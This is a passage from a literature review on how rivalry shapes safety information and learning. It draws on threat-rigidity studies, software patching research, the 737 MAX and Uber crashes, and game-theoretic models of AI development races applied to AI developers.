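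The threat of losing knowledge may also make a company rigid. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov followed companies over time in a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events expose some companies to a threat and spare others. They found that the threat could make companies' research and development less dynamic, although some companies stayed adaptable. AI developers have reason to fear this kind of loss, since researchers can take what they know to a rival.

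### Newspapers and the internet

In a 2005 study, Clark Gilbert examined how American newspapers dealt with the rise of digital media, which threatened their readership and advertising. Earlier writers had generally treated a company's failure to adapt as a single thing, inertia. Gilbert divided it into resource rigidity, a failure to change where money and staff go, and routine rigidity, a failure to change how the organisation uses them. This distinction helps explain how a company can respond energetically to a threat and still change very little.

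When managers saw digital media as a threat to the newspaper, they committed money to it that they would otherwise have kept for print. But the same sense of threat led them to centralise authority, experiment less and rely on what the newspaper already had. Many newspapers ended up with well-funded websites that reproduced the printed paper.

A safety team could respond the same way. Suppose a rival's model causes a public scandal and a developer doubles its safety testing budget. If staff spend the extra money running last year's tests twice as often, resource rigidity has fallen but routine rigidity has not. The system card would show far more testing, but the team would be no more likely to discover a hazard that the old tests miss.

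Gilbert found that newspaper companies were more likely to set up their online business as a separate unit when outsiders helped decide how to respond to digital media. Managers of the separate units could treat digital media as an opportunity, because the parent company had already funded them in response to the threat, and they were freer to abandon the routines of print. These outsiders had more influence over company decisions than most outside testers of AI systems have. Gilbert could not choose which newspapers involved outsiders, so those that did may already have been more willing to change.

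Separation may suit an online newspaper better than a developer's safety team, because the newspaper could succeed by attracting its own readers, while a safety team has to affect other teams' launches. Separating the safety team from the rest of the company might help it try new methods, but might also make its findings easier to ignore.

Rigid routines can also coexist with a great deal of invention. Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action*, studied every company in the carburettor industry over twenty years, as a new technology threatened to replace carburettors. The companies moved resources around and recombined what they knew rather than simply clinging to old designs, and their innovative performance rose sharply, which Furr and Snow call a "last gasp". Such a burst can help established companies defeat the new technology, or it can give them false hope. For an AI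 developer, the equivalent might be a flood of improvements to a kind of safeguard that the next generation of models will make obsolete.

Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors later repeated Gilbert's work with case studies of German book retailers and European mobile telecom companies. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, ESCP business school's digest of their article, reports that they could not explain the companies' behavior with a single scale from threat to opportunity. They needed two scales, one for whether managers expected a loss or a gain and another for how much control managers thought they had.

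Gilbert had concluded that perceiving a threat was necessary and sufficient for managers to release resources. In the replication, managers who expected a loss released resources only when they felt a medium amount of control. One possible explanation is that managers with very little control see no point in investing and those with a lot see no urgency. Managers who expected a gain could also release resources if they felt in control, so a threat was not necessary. The replication supported Gilbert on separate units, which developed their own identity and experimented more. It covered only two industries, and the researchers drew their two scales from the same cases that they used the scales to explain, so the finding about medium control needs a test on other companies.

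### When a threat widens the search

DeBode and Mazzei reviewed more than four decades of research on threat rigidity and concluded that many researchers had used the theory without keeping to its assumptions and core arguments. This makes the results hard to combine. Gladstein and Reilly measured information processing, Gilbert looked at routines, and Mannor and colleagues looked at advisers and strategic risk. Each of their findings could be called rigidity, but a company might show one of these effects and not the others. DeBode and Mazzei also call for studies that follow the effects over time and across individuals, groups and organisations. Researchers would need such studies to see whether an executive's anxiety ever affects the safety team.

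The evidence is therefore too mixed to say whether pressure generally narrows or widens what an organisation learns. It does give some reason to expect the response to depend on conditions, and the best-supported of these is the kind of threat. Managers tend to start a search when they can measure a loss and believe they can reverse it, and to return to routine when they can't explain it. A developer that learns exactly how a rival's safeguard outperformed its own faces the first kind of loss, while an unexplained jump in a rival's capabilities is closer to the second.

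A shortage of time probably narrows the search for information. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead reviewed laboratory research on groupthink in 1995 and concluded that outside threats, especially time pressure, appear to promote its symptoms and lead to poor decisions. Problemistic search also takes time, because people try nearby solutions first. If a launch is two weeks away and the team needs two weeks to find that the obvious fixes don't work, it won't consult an unfamiliar expert before the launch, even if nobody feels threatened.

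The evidence on slack is weaker. The successful companies in Daft, Sormunen and Parks's study scanned more widely, and George and colleagues cite interviews in which managers said greater assets made them more comfortable taking risks. But the same managers thought risks were easier to justify after missing a target than from a strong position, so a well-resourced developer in a strong position may be able to search more widely without particularly wanting to.

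Who controls the response to competitive pressure affects what a team hears and how it uses that information. Anxious executives who plan with loyalists are unlikely to hear that their usual tests are inadequate. Gilbert's newspaper study suggests that outsiders do most to change routines when they take part early, while managers are still deciding how to respond. If an AI developer brings in a tester a week before launch, after executives have fixed the date and the safeguards, the company may learn about a flaw in the model, but the tester has little chance to change how the company looks for flaws.

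## Rivalry and safety information in software, aerospace and self-driving cars

Software companies compete for customers but face many of the same attackers. When a company works out how someone broke into its systems, its rivals could use that information too, and the company can choose whether to share it.

### When competitors gain by sharing

In January 2001, 19 large American technology companies announced a centre for sharing information about vulnerabilities, attacks and remedies. The US government had encouraged several industries to set up such centres. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) uses game theory to work out when competing companies would have a reason to use one.

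Reporting a computer break-in is risky for a company because a leak could frighten customers. In 2003 Next Generation Software Services stopped working with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre. It claimed that CERT had passed the company's warnings to outsiders, including potential competitors.

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, two companies sell similar products. Each decides how much to spend on security (t) and what share of its security information to reveal (s, from 0 to 1), and then sets its price (p). These equations give the sales of company 1:

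q₁ = a₁ − b × p₁ + k × p₂ + B₁

B₁ = t₁ − λ × t₂ + d × t₂ × s₂ − g₁

The starting demand is a₁, and b measures how strongly a higher price drives customers away. The value of k is larger when the two products are more alike, because more customers then switch to company 1 if company 2 raises its price. B₁ is the effect of security on demand. Company 1 gains customers by spending on security and loses some when its rival spends more and looks safer. It also gains customers when the rival shares information (d × t₂ × s₂), because they are then more confident that company 1's security efforts will work. The last term, g₁, is the cost of leaks, which grows as company 1 reveals more.

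Company 1's own sharing appears only in g₁, as a cost. Company 1 benefits indirectly, because its sharing raises demand for company 2's product, so company 2 charges more, which lets company 1 charge more too. Each company shares up to the point where the gain from higher prices no longer outweighs the extra risk of a leak.

A hypothetical case shows how this depends on competition. If b and d equal 1, both companies spend 2 on security, and the leakage cost is g₁ = s₁² − 0.5 × s₂², each company reveals a share of 2k / (4 − k).

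| How alike the products are (k) | Share of security information revealed |
|---|---|
| 0 (no competition) | 0% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 58% |

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, closer rivals share more information because they have more to lose from a price war, and sharing makes one less severe. Companies with no rivals share nothing. The result depends on customers gaining confidence in one company's product when the other company shares. If this effect were negative, neither company would share anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also discuss an earlier model without this effect on demand, in which companies that shared information had less reason to invest in security.

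AI developers compete on price, but they also compete to release the most capable model, which Gal-Or and Ghose's equations don't account for. If telling a rival about a safeguard helped the rival launch a month sooner, sharing would hurt the developer in a way the equations leave out, and closer competition might then reduce sharing.

### How fast competitors fix known flaws

When a vendor learns of a flaw in its software, its users remain exposed until it releases a patch. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by many vendors with flaws shared by only a few. The researchers found that vendors' patching times responded both to rivals with the same flaw and to companies in other markets that shared it.

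*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the work, estimated how much two pressures speed up patch releases. Once one vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it, find the flaw and use it against everyone who has not patched yet. That threat brought patches forward by about 24 days. Customers can also compare vendors and punish the slow ones, which brought patches forward by 52 days on average. A vendor with 10 per cent higher sales of the product released its patch about 2.5 days sooner.

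Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached a different conclusion about web browsers. Across 586 browser flaws patched from 2007 to 2016, vendors released patches faster when fewer companies held most of the market. This advantage shrank when one company became too dominant.

Jo explains this with a model in which browsers are free and companies attract users through better security. With n equal companies, each one's best level of security is:

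s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1) / n² × a / φ]

B is the share of users who never switch browsers, a is the revenue from each user, and φ is the cost of improving security. If B is 0 and a / φ is 1, the level depends only on the number of companies:

| Companies in the market | Security level each chooses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.30 |

A monopolist in this model spends nothing, because its users have no alternative. Spending per company is highest when there are two. As more companies enter, each can win fewer users by improving, so each spends less. Users who never switch weaken the incentive further, so Jo expects a very dominant company to be slower.

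The two findings are compatible because Arora and colleagues counted the vendors that shared a flaw, across many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003, whereas Jo counted rivals in one market. A vendor faces a deadline when another company has the same flaw, but an additional rival may only split the customers among more companies. The number of rivals alone would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly AI developers fix a safeguard.

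Outsiders can also set deadlines for fixing flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, including that of Google's competitors, gives vendors 90 days to fix what it finds. According to Project Zero figures quoted in *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster* (Schneier, 2022), vendors took 52 days on average in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier, and only one flaw went past the deadline and its 14-day grace period. The figures include no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, so other changes could explain the improvement. But *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, a 2010 study using CERT data, found that publishing a flaw speeds up its repair.

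Hurrying to release patches does not lead vendors to coordinate their releases. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that each affected several vendors' products and found median delays of 35 days to more than a year between the first patch and the last. Attackers could use the flaw against the slower vendors' customers throughout that time.

All these studies measure uptake, meaning how soon a vendor acts on a flaw it already knows about. A company under competitive pressure could patch quickly while talking to fewer researchers about possible flaws that nobody has found yet.

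### Rockets that fail in public

An exploding rocket is much harder to hide than a break-in at a software company. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the companies and agencies that launched spacecraft into orbit between 1957 and 2004. For much of that time the main rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union. Later, commercial companies competed to launch other people's satellites.

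Organisations generally get better at launching rockets as they gain experience. Madsen and Desai compared the effects of past successes and past failures, and found that organisations learned more from failures and retained those lessons longer. How much they learned from a failure depended on its size and on the organisation's prior experience.

As an illustration with invented rates, suppose an organisation loses 10 per cent of its knowledge from failures each year and 30 per cent of its knowledge from successes. After five years it would still have 59 per cent of what it learned from a failure and 17 per cent of what it learned from a success.

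One likely reason is that failures get investigated. After the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, killing its crew of seven, a special commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. A successful flight rarely gets that much attention, even if it nearly went wrong.

A company can learn from a rival's failure without suffering the loss itself, but it is more likely to misread that failure than its own. Competitors can watch a rocket explode without learning why, and they need to know the cause before they can check their own designs for it. Under Cyert and March's rule, organisations set targets partly by comparing themselves with similar organisations, so a rival's accident can also make an organisation's own record look good enough. The same explosion could prompt one company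 to inspect its engines and reassure another that it is ahead.

A 2010 University of Colorado Denver news release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, describes space launch failures as high profile and hard to conceal. An AI developer's failures are often much less visible. If a model gives thousands of people slightly dangerous medical advice, there may be no single event to investigate, and rivals may never hear about it.

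### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an example of a specific rival affecting a company's safety decisions. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing could design a new aircraft or modify its existing 737. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper. It would also let Boeing certify the aircraft as a variant, so airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

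The modified aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down to compensate. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it act on a single sensor's reading, judging each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed.

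A US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that competition with the Airbus A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led to extensive efforts to cut costs and stay on schedule. The committee relied on Boeing's own records, so the evidence that a rival affected the company's decisions is unusually direct.

The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and pilots. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It also did not disclose a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

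It is harder to show that competition caused Boeing to withhold any particular fact. Boeing had a clear commercial motive, because a prominent new system might have led the FAA to require simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that happened. But a company without a close rival might also hide an embarrassing test result, and some people at Boeing may have believed that MCAS was too minor to mention.

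The FAA had the legal power to ask Boeing for more information. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing employees, acting as the FAA's representatives, did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. According to the congressional investigation, FAA managers also overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns. A regulator with access to a company can therefore still depend on that company for most of its information.

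Because Boeing told outsiders less about MCAS, they could give it less useful feedback. A pilot who had known about the system might have warned that a crew dealing with several alarms would need more than four seconds to respond. Outside testers of AI models face a similar problem if a developer doesn't tell them how it trained a model or which safeguards have already failed. The developer might consult as many testers as before and still get less useful advice.

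### Crash data as a competitive asset

Companies developing self-driving cars need data on crashes, near misses and other rare situations from many roads. One company's records of a crash or near miss could help all the others avoid the same mistake. In one experiment, a lack of unusual cases in the training data reduced the average share of objects a system detected to 12.8 per cent.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking at her phone. The board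 gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

The crash shows poor safety practice in a competitive industry, but the board did not mention competition in its statement of cause. The crash is therefore weaker evidence than the Boeing case that a rival contributed to poor practice. Because the NTSB obtained the car's records and published its analysis, Uber's competitors could learn how the software had failed, whether or not Uber wanted to tell them.

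Self-driving car companies rarely share crash data by choice. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees who worked with crash and near-crash data at these companies to find out why (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025). The employees explained that a useful dataset takes a lot of work to build and reveals how the company improves its models. They said sharing it was politically difficult even between teams in the same company. They also regarded safety knowledge as private and as a source of competitive advantage.

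Gal-Or and Ghose assumed that a company that describes its weaknesses mainly risks a leak. A self-driving company that does so could also give a rival the results of years of work. AI developers face this second risk too, because a large collection of successful jailbreaks, with the training examples that stop them, is itself valuable to rivals. Publishing a few examples might warn others without giving the collection away.

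Companies are legally required to report crashes to American authorities, but the forms leave out much of what a researcher would need. Sandhaus and colleagues found that even the most comprehensive crash datasets lack the exact time, the speed at the moment of the crash and detailed records of movement. The datasets that companies release voluntarily consist mostly of ordinary driving. A regulator could therefore use the available data to count crashes but might not be able to explain them.

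Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could add dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing the models that handle them. They also suggest that universities could hold data on companies' behalf. Both proposals are meant to share hazards, which everyone needs to know about, while keeping each company's solutions private. The researchers' interviews help explain why companies are reluctant to share, but with 12 participants and no comparison between companies under more and less competitive pressure, they cannot show that competition increased this reluctance.

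### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. On the night before the disaster, engineers argued that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

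Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are vulnerable to the same gradual change. They identify four mechanisms in the cases of Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. Divisions within an organisation keep information from the people who need it, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Overseers become less independent of those they oversee. At an AI developer, people could complete every required test while gradually accepting worse results.

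Only one of these three accidents, that of the 737 MAX, clearly involved a commercial rival. Barkett and colleagues attribute the pressure at NASA to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. They emphasise the complicated system at Three Mile Island and the operators' habit of handling faults informally. If the mechanisms can develop without a competitor, finding them at an AI developer wouldn't show that competition caused them.

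Another problem is that cases chosen because they ended in disaster do not show how common the same mechanisms are in safe organisations. Suppose that one organisation in ten has a disaster, and that 90 per cent of those organisations show the mechanisms beforehand. If 80 per cent of the safe organisations also show them, an organisation with the mechanisms has an 11 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 10 per cent for organisations overall. If 20 per cent of the safe ones show them, the chance is 33 per cent. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases do not show how often the mechanisms lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the mechanisms in every industry it examined, from healthcare to rail. That makes it more likely that AI developers have them, but less clear that the mechanisms predict disaster.

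They are also mistaken to call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, because a safe flight is weak evidence. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. With a 5 per cent risk of disaster on each flight, a spacecraft would still complete 24 flights safely about 29 per cent of the time. The earlier successes could therefore rule out a very high risk, but the remaining risk could still be unacceptable. They were also little evidence that launching in unusual cold was safe. A new AI model may differ from the last one by more than one shuttle flight differed from the next, so an uneventful earlier release should be even weaker evidence of safety.

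Some of the evidence about AI is thin. Barkett and colleagues claim that AI developers have shifted the burden of proof to those arguing for caution, exactly as NASA did, but they mostly cite theoretical and policy writing about AI races, not observations of how developers approve releases. They also treat the departures of safety researchers as a sign of structural secrecy, but later accept that departures are equally consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They write that the expertise to assess advanced models accumulates only where people build them, but Brundage and colleagues reported that government institutes found safety problems in unreleased models.

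They propose testing their argument by collecting successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and comparing the dates of changes with events. If developers are learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, changes should follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive.

This is a useful test, but a rival's launch can be both kinds of event, since a more capable model may also reveal a new hazard. Launches are also so frequent that many rule changes would follow one by chance. If rivals made one important announcement a month on average, at random times, about 63 per cent of 30-day periods would contain at least one. A researcher would have to show that changes followed announcements more often than that. Looser rules could also be justified if better evidence had shown a risk to be smaller than expected, so the researcher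 would need to examine the reasons for each change as well as its date.

### What carries over to AI developers

Investigators in the launch, aircraft and self-driving cases could start from visible harm. Some AI failures are equally visible, such as a system breaking into another company's computers. Others are spread across many users, or look like ordinary mistakes until somebody compares them. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI failures are harder to trace than a damaged seal. The finding that organisations learn best from failure may therefore apply much less to an AI developer's incidents that are hard to notice than to its dramatic ones.

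Liability, a company's legal responsibility for the harm it causes, could increase or reduce the flow of information. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for hazards early, but a written report of a hazard can become evidence against it in court. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, this corresponds to a higher cost of leaks, and doubling that cost in the example above would halve the share of information each company revealed. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modelled on an existing aviation system. This would make admitting a mistake less risky, but it would not remove the advantage that employees at self-driving car companies saw in keeping data private.

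An outside body with access can publish information even if the company would prefer it didn't. Barkett and colleagues recommend an investigator like the NTSB, which is independent of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. They compare AI developers with Boeing because developers write their own safety frameworks, run many of the tests and decide whether they have passed. The comparison is strongest where regulators or testers rely on the developer's own analysis instead of running their own tests on an unreleased model.

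Shared suppliers could help safety information reach rivals, as shared flaws did in software. AI developers use some of the same software and hire some of the same outside testers. A vulnerability in a common software library would probably press them to patch quickly, the effect Arora and colleagues measured, because one company's patch could expose the others to attack. A jailbreak that works on several models might not create the same urgency, because a developer can retrain its model without publishing anything that shows attackers or rivals what it fixed. A tester that works for several developers would be well placed to notice a weakness they share, but could warn the others only if its contracts allowed it.

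## Models and experiments on AI races, 2013 to 2026

Accidents and industry records show rivalry alongside poor safety practice, but they rarely show how much the rivalry contributed. Researchers who build race models instead assume what each competitor wants and knows, then work out how careful it would choose to be.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and later race models often start from it.

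Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so they reduce its score:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while another has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.3. The less able team wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and its AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

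A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for companies, suggests that a company might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because coming first may not be worth much more than coming second, or because a disaster might damage the wider economy.

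### How the leader chooses

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. The easiest case to follow is the one where every team knows every other team's capability.

The leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also about what winning would then be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It will therefore hold back as long as:

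s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the runner-up to overtake. This level is Δ / e, or 1 if the lead Δ is larger than e. The following examples show the safety level for a large and a small lead when e is 0.5.

| | Lead of 0.4 | Lead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level, Δ / e | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Runner-up's payoff if it overtakes | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
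| Runner-up's payoff if it holds back | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 90% |

The leading team's skill affects the danger only by changing the size of its lead, so two excellent teams with a small gap between them are as dangerous as two mediocre teams with the same gap.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also considered two settings in which teams know less. In the first, each team knows only its own capability, c, and with n teams it chooses a safety level of c / (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. In the second, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1 / n of cases where the team would have won anyway.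 The gain and loss balance when s = µ / (en). If this value is 1 or more, teams take full precautions.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for three sets of values:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

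In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows where it or any other team stands. Each team must then choose one safety level without knowing whether the race is close, and cutting corners would make no difference if it turned out to be far ahead or far behind. Once teams learn that they are almost level, they know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Some leaders learn instead that they can be careful and still win, but that benefit is too small to offset the added risk.

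The rest of the pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last column, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals.

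In this model, "information" means only information about capability. Every team already knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, so an outside tester would have nothing to tell it. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of publishing how close the competitors are, but not to withhold information about a jailbreak or a failed safeguard.

### Races that are harder to call

In the original model, even the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought this was extreme and allowed for luck. A common formula of the type they used gives a team's chance of beating one rival as:

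P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The higher the number m, the more likely the team in front is to win. With a lead of 0.05, it wins 99 per cent of the time if m is 100 and 62 per cent if m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues had in effect made m infinite, so the team in front always won.

Emery and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In less decisive races, competitors gain less by cutting corners on safety, and those who discover that their capabilities are far apart become more careful. The later version of the paper, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, reaches the same conclusion. AI developers release models repeatedly, and a company that is slightly behind can still sell its product, so the commercial race looks less decisive than the one in the 2013 model.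 It could become more decisive if one company's system started improving itself much faster than the others.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Races became more dangerous the more the losers' precautions mattered, partly because losers tend to be the teams that take the fewest precautions, and partly because each team can rely on the others to be careful. This matters for AI developers because companies that aren't in the lead also release models.

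Secrecy may cause its own problems in a long race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two companies that choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities made it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace, plausibly because neither could be sure the other was holding back.

### When safety pays

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't usually compete by dropping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) thought the most plausible explanation was that established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

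They considered three ways in which a company might bear that cost. Market forces reward safety if customers want safer products and can identify them, and if the company itself knows how safe its product is. Liability rewards safety if victims can show who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Regulation rewards safety if regulators understand the technology well enough to set sensible rules and companies can't avoid them by moving elsewhere.

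Askell and colleagues argued that AI often doesn't meet these conditions. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and even its developer may not understand it well. Some harms fall on people who never used the product, and others are too spread out to trace to one company. A disaster could also cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so the company has less reason to prevent the worst cases than the moderately bad ones.

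All three mechanisms depend on people outside the company finding out about hazards. If outsiders can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, customers can't pay extra for the safe one, and courts and regulators have little evidence to act on. What outsiders know could therefore change how competition affects safety, as well as being affected by competition itself.

Even with good incentives, companies may need to trust each other to keep up their precautions. Askell and colleagues described this with four payoffs. A company gets a if both companies are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is careful, and d if neither is. If p is the chance it gives to its rival being careful, it should be careful when:

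p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose a is 10, b is 0, c is 7 and d is 4. The company should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than 57 per cent. If liability reduces c, the reward for being the only careless company, from 7 to 5, that threshold falls to 44 per cent. But if c were 12, the company would do better by being careless even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

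Cooperation is therefore more likely when companies trust each other, gain a lot if all of them are careful, and lose a lot if none of them are. It is also more likely when a company gains little by cheating and its careful rival loses little as a result. A close race increases the gain from cheating, which agrees with what Armstrong and colleagues found about small leads.

Askell and colleagues recommended that developers build trust by being more open about how they work, for example by explaining release decisions, inviting visitors into the lab and paying outsiders to find bugs. This is consistent with the warning about knowing rivals' capabilities, because a company has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is almost level, but less reason if it learns that the rival is running its safety tests. The same measures might also bring in useful information, since visitors and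 bug hunters can tell a developer about hazards.

Past attempts at cooperation have had mixed results. Askell and colleagues judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice, generally more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemicals industry. They suggested that the nuclear programme may have done better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose serious penalties.

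*The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a competitor that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer if both sides prefer it to a race. When the rewards for leading are high, whether such a bargain is possible depends on how far apart the two competitors are.

### More companies, less safety?

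*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. As more companies join the race, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

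Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race.

Suppose that AGI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every company would lose 100, and that without a catastrophe the winner would gain 60. A company that wins can expect 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 100 = −52. If it drops out and a rival wins, it can expect −70. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if it can't stop the others, it does better by trying to win. *The Suicide Region* (2025), a separate model of the AGI race, similarly concludes that the race will stop only if companies have to bear the losses from a catastrophe themselves.

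In the Chicago model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed, but it increases the danger when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore help or harm, depending on the number of competitors. A company that convincingly commits to going slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down, which is relevant to the promises real developers have made about what they will do if rivals press ahead.

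These results depend heavily on the assumptions that coming first is enormously valuable and that speed and safety compete for the same resources. A safety team that makes a model more reliable could help sell it, which would weaken the trade-off. In Jo's model of web browsers, for instance, security attracted users, so the arrival of a first rival raised spending on it.

The effect of adding companies also depends on the model. In the Chicago model, more competitors divide a fixed pool of industry resources and together spend more of it on speed. In the earlier *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. Polborn also worked on the Chicago model, and the two models appeared within about a year of each other. Neither used data from AI developers, so they can't show which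 effect to expect among them.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a small race of this kind. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the decisions of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant.

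In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

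The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, players who made the same choice every time could expect these earnings:

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
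|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, rival Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe, rival Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, rival Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, rival Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

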